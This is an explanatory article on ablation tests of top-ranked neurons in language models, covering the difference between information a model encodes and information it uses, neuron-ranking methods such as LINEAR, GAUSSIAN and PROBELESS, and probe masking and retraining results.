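# Ablation tests of top-ranked neurons: whether language models use the linguistic information their neurons encode

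## Neurons, linguistic properties, and the difference between encoding and use

Ablation tests of top-ranked neurons are experiments on language models, the neural networks that predict words from their context. Researchers first rank a model's neurons, the numbers in its internal state, by how much information each one carries about a linguistic property such as the tense of a verb. They then turn off or alter the top-ranked neurons and record the effect on the output. If the output changes in the expected way, the model relied on those neurons for tense. If nothing changes, those neurons may encode information that the model does not need.

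Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small classifiers to recover grammatical information from language models' internal representations, often successfully. Ablation tests are needed because recovering this information does not show that the models use it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erased such information from BERT, a widely studied language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that a property could be easy to recover even if the model did not use it to predict words.

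### Representations and neurons

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The first list comes from a lookup table, and each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The model uses the final list to score every word in its vocabulary. The lists in between are called hidden representations. In multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages, each word has a list of 768 numbers at each layer. When the model splits a word into pieces, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) averages the pieces' lists to get one list for the word.

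A neuron is one position in such a list, as Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues define it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, extends the word to one dimension of the output of any component, so a layer of the basic BERT model has 768 neurons and a single attention head has 64. Other papers call the same thing a "unit", "feature" or "expert". Some studies use "neuron" to mean a unit inside a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that processes each word separately, and a count of neurons in one sense does not apply to the other.

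The models studied in this literature include recurrent networks and BERT-style models. Recurrent networks read a sentence word by word, updating an internal state as they go. Dalvi and colleagues studied two of these, a translation model and a language model, both built from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) with 500-dimensional states. BERT-style models are transformers, which use attention to let each word draw directly on the others. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so its representation of a word reflects the whole sentence.

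Generative transformers, the models behind current chatbots, predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe these models as having parallel "residual streams", one for each position in the text. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. A neuron in the stream therefore holds the sum of many layers' contributions, and setting it to zero removes them all at once.

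### Linguistic properties

A linguistic property is a labelled feature of a word or sentence. Sajjad and colleagues use the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" and give "receives" the part-of-speech tag VBZ, which stands for a verb in the third person singular present. That one tag already contains a tense and a number. Written out separately, the labels look like this:

| Word | Part of speech | Tense | Number |
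|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | proper noun | – | singular |
| receives | verb | present | singular |
| Netanyahu | proper noun | – | singular |
| in | preposition | – | – |
| the | determiner | – | – |
| capital | common noun | – | singular |
| of | preposition | – | – |
| USA | proper noun | – | singular |

Antverg and Belinkov test a property only on words that possess it, so their experiments on tense exclude English prepositions. Researchers also label grammatical gender, broad classes of meaning, a word's position in the sentence, and syntactic depth (how far down a word sits in the sentence's parse tree).

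### Probes and ablations

A probe is a separate classifier that predicts a linguistic property from a model's internal values. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. Dalvi and colleagues built their probes by running 20,000 sentences through a trained model and recording each word's neuron values with its label. They then fitted a logistic regression, which learns one weight per neuron for each label, and tested it on 4,000 other sentences. The probe of the translation model predicted English part-of-speech tags with 93.5% accuracy, but guessing each word's most frequent tag gives 91.6%, so a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The language model stays frozen throughout and is not used again after it has produced the neuron values.

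An ablation removes a neuron's contribution by fixing its value, most often at zero. The experimenter runs a sentence through the network up to the chosen layer, overwrites the chosen neurons' values, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the original. The term is borrowed from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that silencing a single cell is difficult in living tissue, whereas in an artificial network one can silence any neuron and still record all the others. Early work deleted units at random and found that performance usually declines gradually, a pattern that Millière and Buckner trace under the name "graceful degradation". A small ablation should therefore be expected to have a small effect by default, so a targeted ablation needs to be compared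 with a random one.

Dalvi and colleagues use "ablation" for two different experiments. In the first, they zero neurons in the probe's input and measure the probe's accuracy. In the second, they zero neurons in the translation model or language model itself and measure how much worse it performs. Only the second experiment can provide evidence about what the model relies on.

### Encoded and used

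Antverg and Belinkov make the distinction precise by splitting the model at a chosen layer. The first part, E, includes that layer and everything before it, and turns a word w in its sentence into a representation h = E(w). The second part, D, is the rest of the model, including the final step that picks a word, so D(h) is the model's output.

A set of neurons encodes a property if a classifier can predict the property from their values. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosopher's account of what probing experiments establish, puts this in terms of information theory. Let Z be the property. The information that h carries about Z is

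I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the true label a low probability) can never be smaller than that remaining uncertainty. So if past and present are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits proves that h carries at least 0.8 bits about tense. The guarantee runs in one direction only. A probe that fails may simply be the wrong classifier.

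D appears nowhere in this definition. Two models that share E and differ completely in D would give identical results on every probe.

Use is a claim about D. Replace h with an altered version h′, leaving all but the chosen neurons as they were. If D(h′) differs from D(h), the output depends on something in the altered neurons. Antverg and Belinkov do not stop there, because a heavily damaged representation will change the output whatever the damaged neurons encoded. They also require the change to be confined to the property under test. Let L map a word to its lemma (its dictionary form) and let A map it to its label. A successful edit for tense satisfies

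L(D(h′)) = L(D(h)) and A(D(h′)) ≠ A(D(h)).

An intervention that turns "sleeps" into "slept" passes, but one that turns it into "and" fails, even though it also changes the output. The second condition must be relaxed for zeroing, because deleting the information about tense gives no reason to expect the opposite tense. If zeroing works cleanly, the model still predicts some form of "sleep", but neither tense is more likely than the other.

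Some researchers measure use without intervening. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) gives each layer two scores. The first comes from a trained linear probe, and the second comes from passing the layer's representation straight through the model's own final word-scoring matrix, without training anything new. The second score is closer to the model's behaviour than a probe is, but it still skips the layers between the one being scored and the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, object that readouts of this general type can show that a variable is readable at a layer but not that the prediction needs it.

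Philosophers reached a similar distinction by asking when an internal state represents something. Millière and Buckner report three conditions from Harding: the pattern of activity must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be capable of misrepresenting the feature. They argue that ordinary probes provide evidence only for the first. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The third condition is meant to explain errors. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular noun, a representational account should be able to trace the mistake to an internal state that misrepresented the noun as plural.

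Philosophers disagree about which conditions a state must meet to count as a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four, none of which concerns misrepresentation. For a state to represent a feature, it must carry information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the street layout and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. No traveller's behaviour depends on the ink, so the map does not represent it. In the vocabulary of neuron studies, the information about the ink is encoded but not used.

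Harding also shows that an ablation can produce the predicted result for the wrong reason. BERT must fill in the verb in "The man with the children waves at us", and it correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". An experimenter edits the representation to remove grammatical number, and the preference disappears as predicted. But the experimenter doesn't know that the edit has also scrambled the information about which word depends on which. BERT may have been unable to identify the verb's subject even though the information that "man" is singular was still available. Harding proposes checking the edited representation with probes. Every plausible probe for number should become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties should stay almost the same. Harding concedes that this is demanding and that experimenters would have to relax it. Antverg and Belinkov's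 check on the output takes much less work, but it would miss this error because the edit leaves the lemma "wave" intact.

### An informative neuron that nothing reads

A toy model shows how far encoding and use can come apart. Suppose h has two neurons, a and b, and both equal +1 when the context calls for the past tense and −1 when it calls for the present. D chooses between "slept" and "sleeps". It gives "slept" a score of 2a and "sleeps" a score of 0, and the standard softmax formula turns these into a probability of e^(2a) / (e^(2a) + 1) for "slept". In a past-tense sentence the possible interventions give these results:

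| Intervention | a | b | Score for "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Zero b | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Reverse b | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Zero a | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reverse a | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.12 |

A probe reaches 100% accuracy from either neuron alone. No statistic computed from h and the labels can separate the two, because a and b are the same column of numbers on these data. Yet zeroing a leaves the model undecided, while zeroing b changes nothing, because D's rule, 2a, uses only a. If a had the wrong sign in one sentence out of twenty, the probe would even be more accurate with b than with a, at 100% against 95%.

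The null result for b establishes little, because the model does use tense but takes it from a. After a is zeroed, a probe can still recover tense perfectly from b, while the model's choice falls to chance. A claim of use or non-use therefore applies to a property in a particular set of neurons, and evidence that one set is unused is weak evidence about the property elsewhere in the network. Real models are more complicated, since several neurons may contribute to the same behavior and later layers may compensate for a loss.

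Training can plausibly produce neurons like b, because any representation that distinguishes "made" from "makes" carries the tense of both, whether or not a later layer needs tense as such. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same gap between encoding and use in small trained transformers, where they knew in advance which variables mattered. Their models completed strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recently opened one. A linear probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe had found, which were combinations of neurons rather than single ones,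 did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

Depth therefore looks like a property that is encoded but not used. However, the evidence that it is unused came from one kind of intervention. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention mechanism, they found that the directions they had probed help determine where attention goes. They also studied two-layer models with a single attention head, on a task that a single lookup can solve, and they expect that the gap between encoding and use might be weaker on tasks that combine several variables.

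Models can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' representations with those from another image changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from these representations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the same positions, but swapping the representations no longer affected the answer. Selecting a layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have led to the final layer and missed the middle layers, where the intervention had an effect.

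Any ranking that uses only neuron values and labels has the problem of a and b, however sophisticated it is. For each such ranking, we have to ask whether D depends more on the top-ranked neurons for the property in question than on bottom-ranked or randomly selected ones.

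## How neurons are ranked for a linguistic property

An ablation test ablates the first 10, 50 or 100 neurons in a ranking. Ideally, each set would be the most informative of its size. Researchers cannot find these sets exactly for a layer of 768 neurons, so they use approximations based on different ideas of what makes a neuron informative.

### Why nobody computes the best set

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, state the problem formally. Let C be a set of k neurons, and let h[C] be the part of the representation h that contains only their values. The best set is the C that maximises

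Σ log P(z | h[C]),

where z is a word's true label and the sum runs over words that the probe did not see in training.

There are roughly 10^79 ways to choose 50 neurons out of 768. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case without the running time becoming impractical as the number of neurons grows. Scoring each neuron separately and keeping the top 50 may not find the best set, because the two best neurons may duplicate each other while a weaker one supplies what the first lacks. An ideal ranking, in which the top k neurons are the best set of size k for every k, may not exist, because the best pair of neurons need not include the best single neuron.

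A common shortcut is greedy search, which adds one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that helps most. If every candidate set needs its own probe, the first step requires training 768 probes and the second 767. Choosing 50 neurons this way requires more than 37,000 probes for one property in one layer. The methods below avoid this by training a single probe for all sets, or no probe at all.

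### Ranking by a classifier's weights

Dalvi and colleagues train one logistic regression on all the neurons and take the ranking from its weights. Antverg and Belinkov call this method LINEAR. If θ(z) is the classifier's list of weights for label z, the probability of that label is

P(z | h) = exp(θ(z) · h) / Σ exp(θ(z′) · h),

where the sum runs over all labels z′. Training minimises

−Σ log P(z | h) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ².

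The first term penalises wrong predictions. The λ₁ term penalises the absolute size of every weight, which pushes many weights to zero and leaves a few neurons with large ones. The λ₂ term penalises the square of every weight, so it favours spreading weight across correlated neurons over putting it all on one. In the toy model, neurons a and b always hold the same value. A weight of 2 on a alone and a weight of 1 on each give the same λ₁ penalty, but the sum of squared weights is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. The combined penalty, known as the elastic net, therefore gives a and b equal weights and equal ranks. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001. In their grid search on English part-of-speech tags, this lowered the probe's accuracy only from 94.01% to 93.40%.

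For a single label the ranking is simply the order of the absolute weights. For a property with several labels, Dalvi and colleagues build it up in rounds:

1. Choose a small percentage p.
2. For each label, take the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they make up p% of that label's total weight.
3. Pool the neurons from all the labels, and add any new ones to the end of the ranking.
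4. Raise p and repeat until every neuron has a place.

Suppose three neurons have weights of 6, 3 and 1 for "noun" and 1, 2 and 7 for "verb". If p is 60 or less, "noun" contributes only the first neuron and "verb" only the third. When p is above 60, "noun" also contributes the second neuron, because the first no longer makes up the required share of its weight.

Antverg and Belinkov found that in practice this procedure gave every label the same number of places. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, each label gets five of the first ten places, and three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They instead scored each neuron by the mean of its absolute weights over all labels. In the example above, the three neurons score 3.5, 2.5 and 4, so the third now ranks first. This simpler score gave better results in their early experiments, especially for large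 sets of labels. However, it can disadvantage rare labels. A neuron with a weight of 3 for one label out of thirty and 0 for the rest scores 0.1, and it ranks below a neuron with a weight of 0.2 for every label.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that classifier weights are an unreliable way to rank neurons, because they depend on the correlations between neurons, on each neuron's variance and on the regularization penalty. For example, if all of a neuron's values double, the classifier needs only half the weight to make the same predictions, so the neuron drops in the ranking even though it carries the same information.

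### Ranking by a classifier's performance

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead rank neurons by how well a probe predicts the property from them. Their method, which Antverg and Belinkov call GAUSSIAN, describes how the neurons' values are distributed for each label. For past-tense words it estimates a list of means, m(past), and a covariance matrix, S(past), which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. It does the same for present-tense words. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label:

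P(z | h) = p(z) N(h; m(z), S(z)) / Σ p(z′) N(h; m(z′), S(z′)),

where N is the density of the normal (Gaussian) distribution, p(z) is the label's overall frequency, and the sum again runs over all labels.

A normal distribution fitted to all the neurons also gives the distribution for any subset of them. To get a probe for neurons 4, 17 and 300, for example, the researcher keeps only their three means and the 3-by-3 block of covariances between them. The probe does not need retraining for each subset, so greedy search takes little compute. The search first scores each neuron alone by the log-likelihood of held-out labels, then every pair that includes the best neuron, and so on. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues continued to 50 neurons even when an addition lowered the log-likelihood, because a noisy neuron could still improve accuracy.

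Because each label has its own covariance matrix, GAUSSIAN can also use differences in spread. Suppose a neuron's mean is 0 in both tenses, but its standard deviation is 1 in the past and 5 in the present. An extreme value is then more likely to come from the present tense.

GAUSSIAN selects neurons greedily, so unlike LINEAR, it places a near-copy of an already selected neuron far down the list, because the copy adds almost nothing to the score. This helps when the aim is a compact set of informative neurons, but it complicates an ablation test, because zeroing the top 50 may leave copies that the model can still use.

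The method also depends on its assumption that neuron values are normally distributed. In fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, two neurons are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but their values do not look normally distributed. GAUSSIAN did not rank the pair highly, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found it only by fitting a different distribution.

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, keep the greedy search but drop the normal distribution. They train one probe, usually linear, to work with any set of neurons. At each training step they draw a few random sets, set every neuron outside the set to zero in the probe's input, and adjust the probe to predict the label from what remains. In formal terms the set C is a latent (unobserved) variable, and the probe averages over it:

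P(z | h) = Σ P(z | C, h) p(C).

This sum has 2^768 terms. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of P(z | h), which five sampled sets are enough to estimate:

E[log P(z, C | h)] + H(q).

Here q is a learned distribution over sets, E is the average over sets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q, which discourages q from concentrating on a few sets.

The paper tries two forms of q. In Poisson sampling, each neuron has a positive weight w and enters the set independently with probability w / (1 + w), so a neuron with w = 3 appears in three quarters of the sets. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the set, with every size equally likely, and then draws a set of that size with probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. Small sets come up more often than in Poisson sampling. LINEAR is the special case in which every draw contains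 all the neurons. After training, a greedy search on separate validation data ranks the neurons.

A single probe shared across all sets of neurons captures less information about a property than a probe retrained from scratch for each set. Stańczak and colleagues compared the two approaches on six properties in six languages. With 50 randomly chosen neurons, the retrained probe accounted for 36% of the uncertainty about the property on average, and the shared probe with conditional Poisson sampling accounted for 21%. The shared probe still outperformed LINEAR's probe in almost every comparison. It outperformed GAUSSIAN's probe in half of the comparisons with 10 neurons and in 99% of those with 250.

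### Ranking without a classifier

Antverg and Belinkov propose a method that needs no probe, PROBELESS. It first calculates q(z), the average representation of all words with label z. It then scores every neuron by the differences between these averages:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|,

summed over all pairs of labels. For a property with two labels, such as past and present, a neuron's score is just the distance between its two means. The computation consists of averaging and sorting, so it is much faster than the other methods, and the quality of a classifier cannot distort it.

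With three labels, the pairwise distances always add up to twice the gap between the highest and lowest mean, so the middle mean doesn't affect the score. A neuron with means of 0, 0 and 5 for masculine, feminine and neuter scores 10, and so does a neuron with means of 0, 2.5 and 5, although the first can only pick out neuter and the second can tell all three genders apart.

*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025) also uses no trained classifier, but it starts from sentences instead of labelled words. It uses minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences where one is acceptable and the other is not, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The pairs come from two existing datasets, BLiMP for grammar and COMPS for conceptual knowledge. For every neuron in every layer of Qwen3, a generative model, the method records the neuron's value at the last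 token of each sentence. A correlation-based "separability score" measures how reliably these values separate the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones. The average score peaked in early layers for syntax and morphology, and in middle to late layers for concepts and for phenomena that involve both syntax and semantics.

These scores measure a different property from the one a tense or number ranking targets. A neuron that only encodes number takes both of its values in acceptable sentences, since "The cat sleeps" and "The cats sleep" are both acceptable. On a balanced set of pairs it should therefore score poorly, while a neuron that responds to a mismatch between subject and verb should score well. The neurons this method ranks highly are candidates for detecting violations, and they need not include the neurons that encode number.

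### Two neurons that the methods rank differently

Two ranking methods can put the same two neurons in opposite orders. Suppose neuron A's activation averages 10 for present-tense words and 14 for past-tense words, with a standard deviation of 8 within each tense. Neuron B's averages −1 for present-tense words and +1 for past-tense words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each tense. Within each tense, the two neurons' activations are normally distributed and independent of each other. The two tenses are equally common.

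| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS (difference between means) | 4 | 2 | A |
| Separation (difference divided by standard deviation) | 0.5 | 4 | B |
| LINEAR without a penalty (difference divided by variance) | 0.0625 | 8 | B |
| GAUSSIAN (accuracy from this neuron alone) | 60% | 98% | B |

PROBELESS puts A first because A's mean moves further. The other scores put B first because the two tenses barely overlap in B, whereas in A the difference of 4 almost disappears in the ordinary variation. (GAUSSIAN actually compares log-likelihoods, which give the same order here as accuracy.)

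Ranking A first means assuming that the raw size of the shift matters. This is reasonable if the next layer multiplies both neurons by weights of similar size, because a shift of 4 then changes the result twice as much as a shift of 2. But the same weight also passes on A's much larger noise. Ranking B first means assuming that the rest of the model can amplify a small, clean signal, as a probe can by learning a large weight. The model's actual weights might favour either neuron. With a weight of 1 on A and 0.1 on B, a change of tense alters the next layer's input by 4 through A and 0.2 through B. If B's weight were 10, its contribution would be 20. The figures in the table do not depend on these weights, so they cannot show which neuron the model uses.

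The penalty in LINEAR can also reverse the order. A very strong λ₂ penalty shrinks all the weights towards zero, and their ratio approaches the ratio of the mean differences, 4 to 2. A strong λ₁ penalty has a similar effect, since A is the first neuron to receive any weight as the penalty is reduced. So LINEAR can rank neurons much as PROBELESS does, or in the opposite order, depending on the strength of the penalty, which researchers usually choose to keep the probe accurate.

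### How far the rankings agree

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 neurons from LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. Two random lists of 100 would share about 13 neurons on average (100 × 100 / 768), and three would share about 1.69. The three methods' lists shared more than 1.69 neurons in every combination, though sharing only two would be enough. The largest overlap was usually between LINEAR and PROBELESS, which both give high ranks to neurons that separate the labels.

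Antverg and Belinkov also compared lists across languages. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the PROBELESS rankings for number in Spanish and in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, against the 13 expected by chance. GAUSSIAN's lists hardly overlapped across languages, which they consider a possible weakness of the method. The low overlap could also result from how GAUSSIAN treats duplicates. If several near-identical neurons encode number, small differences in the data determine which one GAUSSIAN selects, so two languages that encode number in the same neurons can still have different lists.

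High overlap under PROBELESS is ambiguous too. A neuron with a wide range of raw values can show a large difference between means for almost any property. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the PROBELESS lists for any two language-property combinations overlapped at least as much as chance predicts, even when the properties differed. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons encode several properties, but a few neurons with unusually large values could produce the same pattern.

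A larger study, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022), found less sharing between languages. It applied the latent-variable probe to the last layer of multilingual models in 43 languages. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 neurons for a property, compared with the 6.5% expected by chance in a layer of 768 neurons. The overlap depended heavily on the property. In multilingual BERT, it was statistically significant for 40% of the 666 language pairs tested for number, 10% of the 300 pairs tested for case, and none of the 105 pairs tested for mood. Related languages tended to share more neurons. Number in Spanish and French is therefore a favourable case, because the two languages are closely related and models often encode number in the same neurons across languages.

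Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compare methods for ranking neurons. Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a property, so they use an idea from voting theory and score each method by how much the other methods agree with its choices. They ranked neurons in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R for one label at a time, for example past-tense verbs against all other words. The methods were PROBELESS, GAUSSIAN, LINEAR, Lasso, Ridge and IoU. Lasso is LINEAR with only the λ₁ penalty, and Ridge is LINEAR with only the λ₂ penalty. IoU (intersection over union) measures the overlap between the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and the words that have the label.

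Their first score, average overlap, takes two lists, divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either list, and averages the result over all the other methods. The second, NeuronVote, adds up each neuron's positions in the other methods' rankings to form a consensus list, and then measures a method's overlap with that list. These are the results for part-of-speech labels in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12:

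| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LINEAR | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| GAUSSIAN | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random order | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Only the best-matched pairs of methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues' summary gives that figure for the methods in general. PROBELESS and LINEAR shared 66% in BERT's first layer, and LINEAR and Lasso shared up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, and GAUSSIAN had no substantial overlap with any of them. Agreement also depended on the layer. In BERT, LINEAR's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while PROBELESS's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to strong correlations among neurons in the last layer.

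PROBELESS, LINEAR and Lasso may agree partly because of the penalties. Fan and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01, a thousand times the value Dalvi and colleagues used, and a stronger penalty pulls the weights towards the differences between means that PROBELESS measures.

### Whether agreement is evidence of importance

Fan and colleagues hypothesise that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative than others, and they treat agreement with other methods as a sign that a method has chosen correctly. They acknowledge that methods with near-identical rankings could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that finds something different. Their own comparison has this problem to some degree, since LINEAR, Lasso and Ridge all fit the same classifier with different penalties. GAUSSIAN's last place is also hard to interpret, because a method that avoids duplicate neurons will disagree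 with methods that list them together, even if all of them have found the same information.

Adding more varied ranking methods to the vote would reduce the influence of similar methods, but it would not connect the vote to the model's behaviour. All six methods calculate their rankings from neuron values and labels. Suppose a layer contains 50 neurons that each encode tense cleanly, with independent noise, but that later layers ignore. Another 10 neurons, on the same scale, encode tense less cleanly, and the model's choice between "sleeps" and "slept" depends on them. The 50 clean neurons have larger differences between means, better separation and larger weights, so PROBELESS, LINEAR and IoU would all rank them above the 10 that the model uses. The vote would correctly identify the neurons that encode tense most clearly, but zeroing all 50 would not change the model's choice of tense.

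Agreement is therefore better evidence about encoding than about use. It can show that a ranking does not depend on the peculiarities of one classifier, which is useful to know before an ablation test. A ranking can also reflect both encoding and use. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted neurons' values in multilingual BERT, the neurons selected by PROBELESS usually changed the targeted property most often. But the evidence of use came from running the altered representations through the rest of the model. Dalvi and colleagues' other ranking uses correlations between separately trained models instead of linguistic labels, but it still relies only on neuron values. A ranking by each neuron's effect on the output also accounts for the later layers.

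## Tests on the probe when neurons are kept or removed

The oldest test of a ranking measures how well a probe predicts the property from only the top-ranked or bottom-ranked neurons. The test ablates neurons in the probe's input, so the result does not depend on the language model's predictions.

Dalvi and colleagues ran the test in two ways on their translation model, whose encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) has 2,000 neurons. In masking, they kept the top or bottom part of the ranking, zeroed all the other neurons in the test data, and ran the probe they had already trained. In retraining, they trained a new probe on the kept neurons alone. With all 2,000 neurons, the original probe tagged 93.5% of English words with the correct part of speech. The smaller sets gave these accuracies:

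| Neurons kept | Masking, top | Masking, bottom | Retraining, top | Retraining, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| 15% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 90.5% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

### Redundancy among the neurons

A new probe trained on only the bottom 10% of neurons, 200 in all, predicts part of speech with 80.6% accuracy. When the original probe is tested on the same neurons with the rest masked, it scores 15.8%, barely above the 14.3% it scored when Dalvi and colleagues made its penalties too strong for it to learn anything. The original probe had given these neurons little weight because other neurons supplied much of the same information, and it was not retrained after the masking.

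The probes retrained on the top and bottom 10% of neurons have no neurons in common, yet either one can predict the correct tag for most words. Their accuracies add up to 169.7%, so at least 69.7% of the test words must have received the correct tag from both.

The toy model was also redundant in this way, since a new probe could still read tense from one neuron after the other was zeroed. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found the same pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. The experiments removed the direction a probe had learned, rather than a single neuron. In 58 of 60 cases, a retrained probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy.

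Masking therefore shows which neurons the probe uses, while retraining shows which neurons encode the property. The bottom 10% of neurons encode part of speech fairly well, but the original probe hardly uses them.

Redundancy may not explain the whole gap between masking and retraining. Stańczak and colleagues note that a probe trained on 768 neurons may work best when few of its inputs are zero. Suppose neuron a is 2 in the past tense and 4 in the present, while neuron b is 3 for every word. A probe can identify the present tense by checking whether a − b is positive. If b is zeroed, a − b is always positive and the probe labels every word "present", even though b carried no information about tense and a still separates the tenses perfectly. Retraining also corrects this kind of error. Better evidence of redundancy is that probes retrained on separate sets of neurons are each accurate.

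Averaged over four tagging tasks, probes retrained on the top 10% of neurons beat those retrained on the bottom 10% by 12.8 percentage points in the translation model and by 25.5 in the language model. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that the translation model spreads information more evenly. They add that the difference could come from the architecture, since the translation model reads sentences in both directions and the language model in only one. The number of neurons may also matter. With layers of the same size, a one-directional model has half as many neurons as a bidirectional one, so 10% would mean 100 neurons instead of 200.

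### Comparison with a lookup table

Retraining the probe on the top 20% of neurons gives 91.2%, which is 2.3 points below the full probe's 93.5% and also below the 91.6% of the most-frequent-tag baseline, which uses no neurons. None of the reduced sets for English part of speech reaches that baseline. Some probes that use every neuron also score below their baselines. For French part of speech, the language model's probe scored 92.4% against a baseline of 92.8%. For French morphological tags, the translation model's probe scored 88.0% against 89.5%. Dalvi and colleagues mention only the French part-of-speech result as an exception.

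Results are stronger on other tasks. In the translation model, a probe retrained on the top 10% of neurons reached 91.4% on German part of speech, against a baseline of 89.3%, and 85.6% on English semantic tags, against 84.2%. Those neurons must carry information that a lookup table lacks, such as the effect of context or clues to the tag of an unfamiliar word. No bottom-ranked set beat its baseline on any task. Much of the information that top- and bottom-ranked neurons share may therefore be the identity of the word, from which a probe can learn the usual tag.

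### Why a ranking does well on its own probe

Dalvi and colleagues took the difference between top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons under masking as evidence that the ranking was correct. However, a ranking based on a probe's weights will almost always pass a test on the same probe. Suppose a probe labels a word by the sign of 4a + b + c, where a, b and c are neuron activations, each either +1 or −1. Since b and c together contribute at most 2 in either direction, the total always has the same sign as a. Keeping only a preserves all of the probe's decisions, and zeroing a changes many of them.

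When neurons vary by roughly similar amounts, those with the largest weights contribute most to the probe's score, so keeping them changes its output least. This follows from arithmetic and would hold even if the labels were random and the probe had memorised them. The masking test confirms that Dalvi and colleagues sorted the weights properly, but it is not an independent check on whether those neurons matter.

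Retraining weakens the circularity because the new probe learns its own weights, but it does not remove the problem entirely. If researchers use the same type of classifier to select and evaluate the neurons, neurons that suit that classifier have an advantage.

Fan and colleagues later measured this advantage on part-of-speech labels in BERT. They took the top neurons from several rankings and trained a linear classifier without penalties on each set. The accuracies, averaged over labels and layers, were:

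| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| PROBELESS | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Random order | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

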